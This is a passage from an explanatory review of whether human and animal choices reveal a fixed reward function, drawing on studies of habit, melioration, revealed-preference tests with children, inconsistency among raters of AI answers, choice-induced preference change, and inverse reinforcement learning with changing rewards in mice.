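Standard reward learning replaces the 1 in the brackets with the reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With three keys, both kinds of learning start at a third for each key. If α is 0.1 and the person presses a wrong key, reward learning lowers that key to 0.30, while the habit formula raises it to 0.40. The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions about mistakes. Collins could tell them apart only because the task had two wrong keys for every picture, since with a single wrong key an observer can't compare one repeated mistake with another. The best version of the model let people learn less from wrong answers than from right ones, but still in the same direction.

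The model with memory and habit fitted better than models with memory and reward learning in all six datasets with reliable feedback. It also fitted better in a seventh, in which 34 people received misleading feedback on some presses, so looking back over many results would have helped them. A model with memory, habit and reward learning could also reproduce people's mistakes, but it did not fit well enough to justify the extra part. In another of these datasets, people behaved the same whether a right answer earned a point or avoided losing one.

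Other researchers continue to include reward learning. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, which appeared before this reanalysis, uses a model that combines memory with reward learning to describe the same kind of task. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question the standard models on different grounds. They found that a running estimate of each option's reward was not enough to explain people's choices in a large dataset, and that successful models needed flexible memories with much richer information about the past. Their result concerns how people store past rewards, so it does not imply that people ignore them.

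The model that Collins proposes still uses reward in part, because its memory component depends on which answers were right. If a child first tidied because she remembered being praised, and later mostly because she had tidied before, her first few evenings of tidying would be better evidence of what she wanted than her hundredth.

### Choosing what pays now and losing overall

People may also repeat an action that leaves them worse off even when they are paying attention to its results. Herrnstein's theory of melioration predicts this for people who choose whichever option currently earns more. *High Level of Construal and Psychological Distance Reduce Melioration* tested this prediction with a game. Button A earned N coins and button B earned N + 3, where N was the number of times the player had pressed A in the last five turns.

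On any given turn, B pays three coins more than A, but a player who always presses A earns five coins a turn, while one who always presses B earns three. If an observer saw a player press B every time and assumed that she understood the game and was patient, the observer would have to conclude that she preferred earning three coins a turn to earning five.

Herrnstein and colleagues found that people in similar games often chose whichever option currently paid more. This reduced their earnings more when a choice affected payments over a longer run of turns, and when it changed how quickly payments came instead of how large they were. Explaining how to earn the most only partly corrected this. If people had merely failed to notice the effect of their choices, a clear explanation should have helped more. The researchers suspected that both motivation and understanding were involved.

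Impatience is not a complete explanation either. In *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice*, Tunney and Shanks (2002) gave people a choice between an option that paid more immediately and one that paid more over the whole game. People mostly chose what was best overall when their choices changed the size of the payments, but chose the immediate advantage when their choices changed the probability of a payment. Someone who simply cared little about the future should have behaved impatiently in both games. Tunney and Shanks then found that people could overcome their preference for the immediate advantage after practising without rewards.

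Payments that depend on chance are much harder to learn from. To distinguish a 40% chance of a payment from a 50% chance with reasonable confidence, a person needs to try each about 200 times. If the chances also shift with her own recent choices, she may never collect enough evidence to notice. Sims and colleagues used this kind of argument to challenge the view that such choices are irrational or impulsive. They concluded that for an unbiased learner who doesn't know how the game works, following the current payments is the best strategy for long-term gain. The losses come from an unusual environment, in which choosing the option that looks better reduces later payments.

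Feedback that reduces uncertainty doesn't always stop people from favouring the immediate advantage. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) repeatedly told people what they could expect to earn and what the best possible earnings were, in a version of the game with uncertain payments. Many still favoured the immediate advantage, as did 19 of 22 people in a similar experiment with frequent feedback about the best possible performance. People can know that a better score is possible without knowing how to reach it, and the researchers suspected that participants could not remember enough of their past choices to work it out. In the experiment with buttons A and B, getting people to think about the game more abstractly, or as if from a distance, made them favour the immediate advantage less.

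Melioration is therefore compatible with a weaker form of the fixed-reward view. People in these games may well want as much money as possible throughout, but an observer can't infer this from their choices without knowing what they believe about the game. Similarly, a child who leaves her toys out each evening because playing is more fun at that moment might still prefer a month in a tidy room to a month in a messy one.

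### How much a repeated action reveals

The value of repetition as evidence depends on how much of it comes from habit. Suppose the child has quarrelled with her father after 60 evenings of praise, and an observer wants to know whether she still wants his praise. If she does, she will tidy on 88% of evenings. If she no longer wants it, she will tidy on 27% of evenings if she plans every evening, but at first on 56% if her behaviour is half habit.

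If she plans, each evening of tidying multiplies the odds that she still wants praise by 88/27, or about 3.3. If her behaviour is half habit, the factor is 88/56, or about 1.6. After three evenings of tidying, an observer who began with even odds would reach about 35 to 1 in the first case and about 4 to 1 in the second. If habit controlled her completely, she would tidy just as often whether or not she still wanted praise, so her tidying would be no evidence that she did.

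An evening when she leaves the toys out is more informative. Even if her behaviour is half habit, it raises the odds that she no longer wants praise by a factor of 44/12, or about 3.7. An observer should therefore give more weight to the times a person breaks a routine than to the many times she keeps it.

A devaluation test would be better still. For a few weeks, the child's father praises her whenever she puts the blocks away, and her grandmother praises her whenever she puts the books away. Then, one afternoon, her father praises her constantly for ten minutes. In the experiments on third-graders, constant praise made further praise from the same adult less effective, but not praise from a stranger. The child then chooses between blocks and books while both adults keep quiet. Suppose the effort of each job has a reward of −1, her grandmother's praise is still worth 3 and her father's is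 now worth 0. A child who acts for praise will then choose the books 95% of the time, while a child with two equally strong habits will choose them half the time.

Her father should check separately that she has had enough of his praise, and give her plenty of time to choose. A preference for the books would then show that she is acting for a result, since habit alone gives her no reason to switch. An even split would still be weaker evidence, because it could mean that she has two habits, still enjoys her father's praise, has forgotten who praises which job, or wants to please them both.

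## Whether people's choices fit a single ranking

A fixed reward function gives every option a number, which ranks the options. If a child has such a function and would rather put away blocks than books, and books than crayons, she should not prefer crayons to blocks. Economists can check for such contradictions without knowing the numbers, and have done so with children as young as five. Researchers have recently found contradictions among people who rate AI systems' answers.

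### A contradiction in two choices

Suppose a girl always prefers more juice and more crisps. From one list of snacks, she picks 3 boxes of juice and 2 bags of crisps over 2 boxes and 4 bags. If her choices follow a single ranking, she likes her pick at least as much as 2 boxes and 4 bags, and therefore more than 2 boxes and 3 bags. From a second list, she picks 2 boxes and 3 bags over 4 boxes and 2 bags, so by the same reasoning she likes 2 boxes and 3 bags more than 3 boxes and 2 bags. Her choices can't fit a single ranking, because it would have to place 3 boxes and 2 bags both above and below 2 boxes and 3 bags.

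*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) uses these quantities to explain the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose a person has shown, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she prefers snack X to snack Y. Under GARP, she will never pick Y when she could have had everything in X and something extra.

In 1967 the economist Sidney Afriat proved that nothing else needs checking. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good could have produced it. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the test as a set of inequalities. The observer looks for a utility U for each purchase, and a positive value of money λ, such that for every pair of purchases k and s

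Uₛ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ × (cost of s − cost of k, both at the prices of purchase k)

Suppose the girl had 8 to spend each time. On the first list, juice cost 2 and crisps cost 1, and on the second the prices were swapped. Each time, the snack she chose cost 8, and the snack she chose the other time would have cost 7. The inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

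The assumption that more is better excludes the all-zero reward, which would otherwise fit anything she did. The test recovers only the order of the utilities, because any rescaling that preserves it fits equally well. Krishnamurthy points out that the test also checks whether any utility function fits before estimating one, whereas the usual forms of inverse reinforcement learning assume that a reward exists.

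Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad a violation is by the money it wastes. The girl spent 8 on a snack, although her other choice showed that she preferred one she could have bought for 7, so her index is 7/8, or 0.875. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

### Crisps and juice in Oregon

Harbaugh and colleagues ran the test on 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 economics undergraduates. Each person received eleven lists of three to seven bundles of crisps and juice, and had 30 seconds to consider each list before circling a favourite. They then went through the lists again and could change their answers. Finally, the researchers picked one list and gave everyone the bundle they had chosen from it.

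| Group | Approximate age | Average violations out of 11 | People with no violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 7 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 11 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 21 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choice | | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The simulation drew at random from the answers participants had given to each list. When it gave every bundle an equal chance instead, violations averaged 8.9.

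The seven-year-olds contradicted themselves far less than if they had chosen at random, and they wasted only about 7% of their implied budgets. The count of violations makes them look less consistent because it includes every choice that conflicts with any other, so one careless answer can turn several sensible ones into violations. The eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the undergraduates. Among 37 of the eleven-year-olds, those with better mathematics scores were not significantly more consistent.

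### Fruit, pencils and toys

Children did worse when a third food was involved. In *Are the smart kids more rational?*, Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2012) asked 100 children in four schools to choose nine times among bundles of grapes, mandarins and biscuits. The choices of 31% of the kindergarten children, 48% of the third graders and 53% of the sixth graders contained no contradictions, compared with 92% of undergraduates in a similar experiment. The children's efficiency index averaged 0.69, and some scored as low as 0.11. Bruyneel and colleagues suggest that an extra food makes the choices harder, especially for younger children.

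Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Choice Errors in Children*, used a simpler task that does not assume children want more of everything. Primary school pupils in and around Naples chose one pencil from every possible set of two or more drawn from four pencils, and did the same with pens. Four pencils make eleven such sets, and a child can choose from them in 20,736 different ways. Of these, 24 fit a ranking, so someone choosing at random would make choices that fit a ranking about once in 860 attempts. The share of children whose choices fitted a ranking rose from 14% in first grade to 47% in fifth grade.

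To explain the failures, Caliari and colleagues suppose that every child has a stable ranking but sometimes overlooks an item. If γ is the chance that she notices any given pencil, and she notices at least one, she picks the better of two with probability

γ / (1 − (1 − γ)²)

At the school in the poorer area, the estimate of γ for pencils was 0.67 in first grade and 0.92 in fifth. At these values, a first grader would pick the better of two pencils 75% of the time, and a fifth grader 93%. But even at 0.92, a child who made all eleven selections would contradict herself at least once about 55% of the time. So a high failure rate is compatible with children having a fixed ranking and occasional lapses of attention.

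Younger children may also not know what they like. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (*The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, 2019) asked children aged 5 to 11 to choose between two toys, two lotteries, or two ways to share things with another child. With toys, the children became more consistent as they learnt what they liked most and least. With sharing, they gradually learnt what they liked most, and with lotteries, what they liked least. If this is right, a six-year-old may contradict herself because she is still discovering her reward function.

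Adults also contradict themselves, at rates that depend on the task. Harbaugh and colleagues cite two experiments with students. In one, 24 of 42 (57%) violated GARP when choosing among many goods. In the other, 9% of 142 did so when dividing money between themselves and someone else. In a 2014 study, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 choices about dividing money between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Their efficiency index averaged about 0.88, and people with higher scores tended to be wealthier.

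### What a pass shows

Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics graduate students and faculty. Most of them chose all juice or all crisps, and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snack they wanted. A child could also pass by habit, without comparing the options. The lists always ran from the most juice to the least, so a child who circled the top line every time would have had a perfect score.

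Some tests are also too easy to pass. When economists apply GARP to ordinary household shopping, prices usually change so little that even erratic shoppers rarely contradict themselves. The Leuven experiment was much harder to pass by luck, because simulated random choices passed only 13% of the time.

Large price changes make the test more demanding but take time to arrange. In a 1973 study at a psychiatric hospital, researchers periodically changed the prices in the patients' shop by large amounts. Between 5% and 50% of the patients violated the axioms, depending on how the researchers treated recording errors. But a patient who bought sweets in one week and tobacco in another may have changed her mind. Harbaugh and colleagues note that if preferences change over time, choices made at different times cannot be used to test rationality. In their experiment with children, they avoided this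 problem by collecting every choice within minutes and using foods that children eat quickly.

So their results don't show whether a child's ranking lasts. Suppose that one evening a girl prefers drawing to tidying and tidying to reading, and that on another evening, after a month of praise, she prefers tidying to both. She could pass a consistency test on either evening, but her choices from the two evenings combined would contradict each other. Her choices would support a fixed reward only if they were consistent on each evening and followed the same ranking on both.

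### Cycles and decoys

The best-known evidence that adults lack a single ranking comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 studied choices between five gambles. The gamble with the best odds offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, and the one with the worst odds offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. The other three were evenly spaced in between. Some people tended to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but they took the better odds when choosing between the two extremes. Their choices formed a cycle that no single ranking fits. Tversky had selected these people because they showed signs of the pattern in a first session, so we can't infer from the experiment how common it is.

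In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that someone can appear to have circular preferences without ever having them. Suppose a person ranks three options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Over many trials, she will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. A single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so for any mixture of rankings the three shares add up to at most 2. Many of the supposed cycles stayed within limits of this kind.

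This defends the idea that people have a consistent ranking at each moment, but not the idea that their reward is fixed. Under the Boltzmann rule with fixed values, the best of the three options should be chosen over each of the others more than half the time. A person who reliably showed the two-thirds pattern would have to be changing her ranking between trials. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, whose apparent cycles can come from a mixture of competing orderings.

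An option that nobody wants can also change what people choose. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that when people are choosing between two options, adding a third that is clearly worse than the first but not the second makes them more likely to choose the first. If a child is torn between 4 juices with 1 bag of crisps and 1 juice with 4 bags, adding 3 juices with 1 bag might lead her to choose the 4 juices. A fixed ranking of the snacks can't explain this unless their values depend on what else is on offer.

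Adding an option can also affect choices in a way that fits a ranking but not the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a child is equally likely to choose a book or a red ball, and someone adds a blue ball that she likes just as much. The rule gives each option a one-third chance, so her chance of choosing the book falls from 50% to 33%. But if she doesn't care about colour, there is no reason for that chance to fall. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music instead of two balls.

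### When raters judge the same AI answer twice

Preference learning relies on the same rule. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each option one score, and these scores fix the size of every preference as well as the options' order. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, then under the model they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models. Votes between closely related models were more one-sided than the models' scores implied. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the misfit was mostly in the size of the preferences. A smaller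 analysis in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model more often than not, but the votes did not fit a consistent order of all the models.

Neither result shows that any individual was inconsistent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data do not identify the voters. Researchers have to ask the same person twice to find out whether raters contradict themselves.

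*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

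A rate of 68% sounds low for people with a fixed reward, but random errors would produce it quite easily. If a rater picks the answer she prefers with probability p each time, and ties don't matter, her two judgements agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. So the result fits raters whose preferences never changed and who made a mistake one time in five, but it fits equally well with raters who made no mistakes and changed their minds on about a third of the pairs. Having raters judge each pair a third time would help tell these explanations apart, because if the errors were random, people would often return to their first answer.

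Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference. They compared scores that the same person had given to the same or similar material, on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of 683 such pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such a reply contains little to like or dislike, so the scores may not have reflected any preference.

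In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs. This overstates the inconsistency, because some of the paired requests differed in harm. Among requests with the same meaning, 29% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Random errors would not fully explain what Ghafouri and colleagues found. The more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases. The inconsistent raters may have been careless or had milder views, but either way, averaging the scores does not cancel out the errors.

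People may not remember which answer they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One person chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. Some people may have noticed the swap and said nothing, and people who forget a choice might still make the same one again. Even so, raters' explanations are weak evidence of what they valued.

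### Cycles within one rater and between several

Raters can be very consistent within a single sitting. In *TASTE* (2026), by Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, ten professional designers compared pairs of AI-generated designs drawn from sets of four. In the released data, no designer preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

This is more consistent than we would expect from independent judgements with ordinary errors. If designers chose the better image 80% of the time in each comparison, about 16% of all sets of three images would form a cycle. The designers kept comparing until they had settled on a ranking, so they probably remembered earlier choices and kept to them. Like the experiment with crisps and juice, the study shows that people can follow one ranking for a few minutes.

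Combining the judgements of several people can create a cycle even if each person is consistent. Suppose three raters have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can score A above B, B above C, and C above A. An observer who sees only the pooled, anonymous votes cannot distinguish these three raters from the single person whose ranking changed from trial to trial.

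Zhu and colleagues found majority cycles among groups of five designers on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on what the designers were judging. Random rankings would produce cycles on 21%. The designers seem to have shared a weak common ranking, with each departing from it in their own way. If they had belonged to factions with opposite tastes, cycles should have been more common than under random rankings.

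Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward function can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also showed that with three or more raters whose rankings follow a standard random model, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. A single cycle among thousands of answers rules out an exact representation, but a reward function could still predict most of the majority's other choices. The theorem does not show that cycles are common among the answers people actually compare.

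Disagreement between raters limits how well their choices can be predicted, even without cycles. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The chatbot users agreed with their own earlier choices at a similar rate, 68%, after three days. The tasks were different, but the similarity suggests that some apparent differences in taste between raters could be day-to-day variation in each person's choices. A developer who asks each rater only once cannot tell the two apart.

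Replacing people with AI judges does not guarantee consistent judgements. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) showed that AI judges comparing long answers could be misled by changes to an answer that kept its meaning. Some developers instead clean the labels before training on them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and conflict with a trusted reward model. This makes a single reward function easier to fit, but later checks of the cleaned labels will find fewer contradictions than the raters produced.

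## Whether people's valuations stay the same across settings and years

The children who chose between crisps and juice finished within minutes, so their consistency shows only that they had a ranking that day. If their reward is fixed, the ranking should also stay the same after they make a choice, in different settings and over the years. Psychologists and economists have tested all three predictions on people. Neuroscientists have also built models of mice in which the reward can change within seconds.

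### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

Choosing between two things may change how much someone likes them. In 2007 Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom looked for this effect in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. They found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, or three colours of sweet that a monkey did, and offered a choice between two of them. Then they offered a choice between the rejected one and the third. Both children and monkeys took the third about 60% of the time, as if they had come to like the rejected one less. They showed no such preference when the experimenter had made the first choice for them.

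In *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, Silver and colleagues (2020) reported a similar effect in seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. They concluded that neither a liking for new things nor an existing preference explained it.

The economist Keith Chen pointed out that the results with children and monkeys could arise without any change in liking. Suppose a child's preferences among three stickers, A, B and C, are too slight for the experimenter to notice. If she chooses A over B, her ranking must be A, B, C, or A, C, B, or C, A, B. She likes C more than B in two of these three rankings, so when she is then offered B and C, we should expect her to choose C about two-thirds of the time. If the experimenter makes the first choice for her, we learn nothing about her ranking and should expect her to choose C half the time.

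Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) made the same objection to the standard experiment with adults. People rank perhaps 15 items, choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth, and then rank everything again. Researchers then calculate the "spread", which is the number of places the chosen item has climbed plus the number the rejected one has fallen.

Suppose 100 people rank a vase seventh and a lamp ninth, then choose between them and rank them again. Seventy-five choose the vase and repeat their first ranking. The other 25 always preferred the lamp but ranked the two carelessly the first time, so they choose the lamp and swap the two in the second ranking. For each of these 25, the chosen item rises two places and the rejected item falls two, which gives a spread of 4. The average spread across all 100 people is 1, although nobody's preferences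 have changed. In real experiments, too, about a quarter of people choose the item they had ranked lower.

Chen and Risen also found a positive spread when people ranked the items twice before choosing, so the choice could not have caused it. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's general proof is wrong as stated and holds only under narrower conditions. The example of the vase and the lamp doesn't depend on that proof.

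Researchers have since found ways to avoid the problem. They can subtract the spread of people who choose only after ranking twice, or have people choose blind, so the choice reveals nothing about what they like. Egan and colleagues later used blind choices with four-year-olds and capuchins, but Izuma and Murayama found flaws in that study too (*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, 2013). In *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (2013), people's ratings of faces did not change when they blindly chose the face they liked less. This fits poorly with the usual theory that people adjust their liking to justify what they chose.

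Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants. Choosing changed people's preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49). The analysis found no sign that unpublished studies with no effect explained the result.

The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no change when participants had to compare the items directly. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large experiment with real money that in effect randomised which lottery each person chose first, and found no later preference for the chosen lottery. Lotteries have stated prizes and odds, so it is harder for people to talk themselves into liking one than a face or a holiday.

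The change may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations three years after choosing them, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them. This comparison doesn't by itself rule out Chen and Risen's objection, because a computer's choice gives no information about what a person already liked.

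On balance, choosing some things probably makes people like them a little more. This counts against a reward function that depends only on outcomes. Habit does not easily explain the effect, because people rate the chosen item higher as well as choosing it again. However, they may be learning about themselves. A child who remembers choosing to tidy could infer that she likes tidying, and so raise her estimate of how rewarding it is without her reward function changing.

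### Values learnt by comparison

People may also value the same outcome differently depending on what else was on offer when they learnt about it. In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues asked people to learn by trial and error which symbol in each pair was better. Some pairs earned them money and others lost it. Afterwards, people tended to prefer the better symbol of a losing pair, which lost money on average, to the worse symbol of a winning pair, which earned money on average.

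Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri studied this further in 2021 with 800 people, who learned about option A alongside B, and about C alongside D.

| Option | Chance of a payment | Payment | Average points | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experimenters then offer new pairs, such as B and C. B earns more than three times as much on average, but people often chose C. Bavard and colleagues explain this by supposing that people rescale each payment by the range of payments they have seen in that pair:

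rescaled payment = (payment − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaling turns both ten points in the first pair and one point in the second into 1, so C seems three times as good as B. This helps during learning because it makes the difference between C and D as easy to notice as the difference between A and B. It causes mistakes only when people choose between options from different pairs. People made more of these mistakes when the original learning was easier, so confusion alone doesn't explain them.

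In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), Molinaro and Collins propose a different explanation. They suggest that people enjoy reaching the goal of getting the better outcome, as well as the points themselves. With points divided by ten to put them on a similar scale, the reward is

r = w × success + (1 − w) × points / 10

where success is 1 for getting the better outcome and 0 otherwise. If w is 0.5, B is worth 0.25 on average and C about 0.41. Any w above about 0.26 makes C more attractive. Across seven studies, this model explained people's choices as well as rescaling did, or better.

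Sets of three options can distinguish the two explanations. If the options pay 2, 6 and 10 points, rescaling gives them values of 0, 0.5 and 1, while the feeling of success is 0, 0 and 1. Bavard and Palminteri later found that people valued middle options less than simple rescaling predicts, which fits the goal explanation, but they explained the result with nonlinear rescaling instead.

The model that Molinaro and Collins propose is compatible with a fixed reward function if success is one of the function's inputs. Rescaling is also compatible with one if people always want points but remember them badly. An observer could test this memory explanation by writing the average payments next to B and C. Someone who had only remembered the payments badly should switch to B, while someone who had enjoyed succeeding with C might stay with it. But an observer who assumed that people value only points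 and remember them accurately would conclude from the original choices that they prefer fewer points to more.

### Risk and patience over the years

Economists often treat a person's willingness to take risks as a lasting part of her preferences. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from 579,114 people who had answered the same questions or done the same tasks at least twice. The data covered 358 measures of three kinds: people's reports of how willing they were to take risks, their reports of how often they did risky things such as drinking or smoking, and their behaviour in tasks such as choosing between gambles.

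The basic statistic is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. A low correlation could mean that people changed or that the measure was inaccurate. Bagaïni and colleagues separated these by looking at how the correlation falls as the gap between the occasions grows. Their model can be written as

correlation after t years = R × (1 − c + c × sᵗ)

R is reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Of the differences that are not error, c is the share that can change, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. Suppose c is 0.5 and s is 0.8. If R is 0.6, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten. If R is 0.25, the correlations are 0.23 and 0.14. Preferences change equally fast in both cases, but someone who saw only the second pair of correlations might think people had hardly any lasting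 preferences.

| Kind of measure | Estimated reliability | Lowest and highest by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

Most of the instability in people's choices between gambles seems to be error. Apart from that error, the three kinds of measure showed a similar mix of change and long-term stability. Stated willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age.

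The distinction between error and change isn't perfect. If a woman is bold on Mondays and cautious on Tuesdays, a model fitted to surveys a year apart will count the difference as error, although her preferences did change. The correlations also show only whether people keep their place relative to others, so they would not fall if everyone became equally more cautious.

Combining many measures reduces the error. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that a general risk score extracted from 39 measures had a reliability of 0.85 over six months in 109 people. *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment* (2017) estimated risk preference by fitting a model to people's choices. The estimates from different visits had an average correlation of 0.57 among people without a psychiatric diagnosis and 0.54 among people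 with depression, and neither group's average risk preference changed.

Patience seems about as stable. In 2009 Kris Kirby reported that students' discount rates correlated at 0.77 over five weeks and 0.63 over 57 weeks. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) used real payments to measure patience in around 1,400 people over two years. The overall pattern of choices stayed the same, and changes in circumstances did not explain why some individuals' choices changed.

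Measures of risk preference hardly agree with one another, which is a bigger difficulty for the idea of a single risk preference. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between different measures, and around 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed, so measurement error is probably not the main cause of the weak agreement. A woman may consistently take risks on a ski slope but avoid them with her savings. A fixed reward function can represent both preferences, but an observer can't learn that function from her skiing alone.

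### Mice that want water and then want to go home

To study changes in reward within an afternoon, which surveys a year apart can't detect, researchers have adapted inverse reinforcement learning to let the inferred reward vary. Their main test case is the seven-hour experiment with mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were short of water and could drink from a spout at one end point, while another ten had enough water and no spout.

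Ashwood and colleagues describe the reward at each moment as a mixture of a few fixed maps:

rₜ(s) = α₁ₜ × u₁(s) + α₂ₜ × u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives a value to every place in the maze, and the weights α change gradually over time. Suppose one map gives 1 to the water spout and another gives 1 to the entrance, where the mouse lives. The mouse heads for water when the weights are 3 and 1, and heads home once they have shifted to 1 and 3. The program updates its estimates of the maps and the weights in turn until neither changes much.

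For the thirsty mice, the program found a map for water and a map for home. Water was worth more when a mouse entered the maze, but after about six seconds home was worth more. For the other mice, it found a map for exploring instead of one for water. In both groups, a reward that changed over time predicted new runs much better than a fixed one. However, Ashwood and colleagues selected about 200 similar runs from each group, so the result may not apply to less regular behaviour.

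Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the gradual change with sudden switches. In their model, a mouse has one of several complete reward functions at any moment, with fixed probabilities of switching between them at each step. For water-deprived mice, the model worked best with two reward functions, which they called "thirsty" and "tired". It predicted the mice's moves better than the gradual model did, and they concluded that motives probably change in steps. But in a simulated test, their method did better even with only one reward function, so some of its advantage may come from estimating rewards better. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue for gradual change, because an animal can do two things at once, such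 as grooming while turning.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) modelled mice as switching between rewards. The chance of switching depended on where the mouse was, and the reward depended on where it had just been. They applied the model to 238 stretches of 500 moves, without first picking out similar runs, and found modes for water, home and exploring. Including the mouse's previous position improved predictions in the maze but worsened them for mice wandering in an empty arena, perhaps because the researchers had merged repeated actions, which distorted the timing.

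*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, May 2026) presents the most recent model, which uses a small neural network with a memory to work out which reward function is active. The scores below are for new stretches of the same maze data. I have converted them into the typical probability each model gave to the mouse's actual move.

| Model | Average log-likelihood | Typical probability |
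|---|---|---|
| Choosing among four moves at random | −1.39 | 25% |
| One fixed reward | −0.87 | 42% |
| Three rewards, method of Ke and colleagues | −0.73 | 48% |
| Three rewards, with the neural network | −0.65 | 52% |
| Six rewards, with the neural network | −0.52 | 59% |

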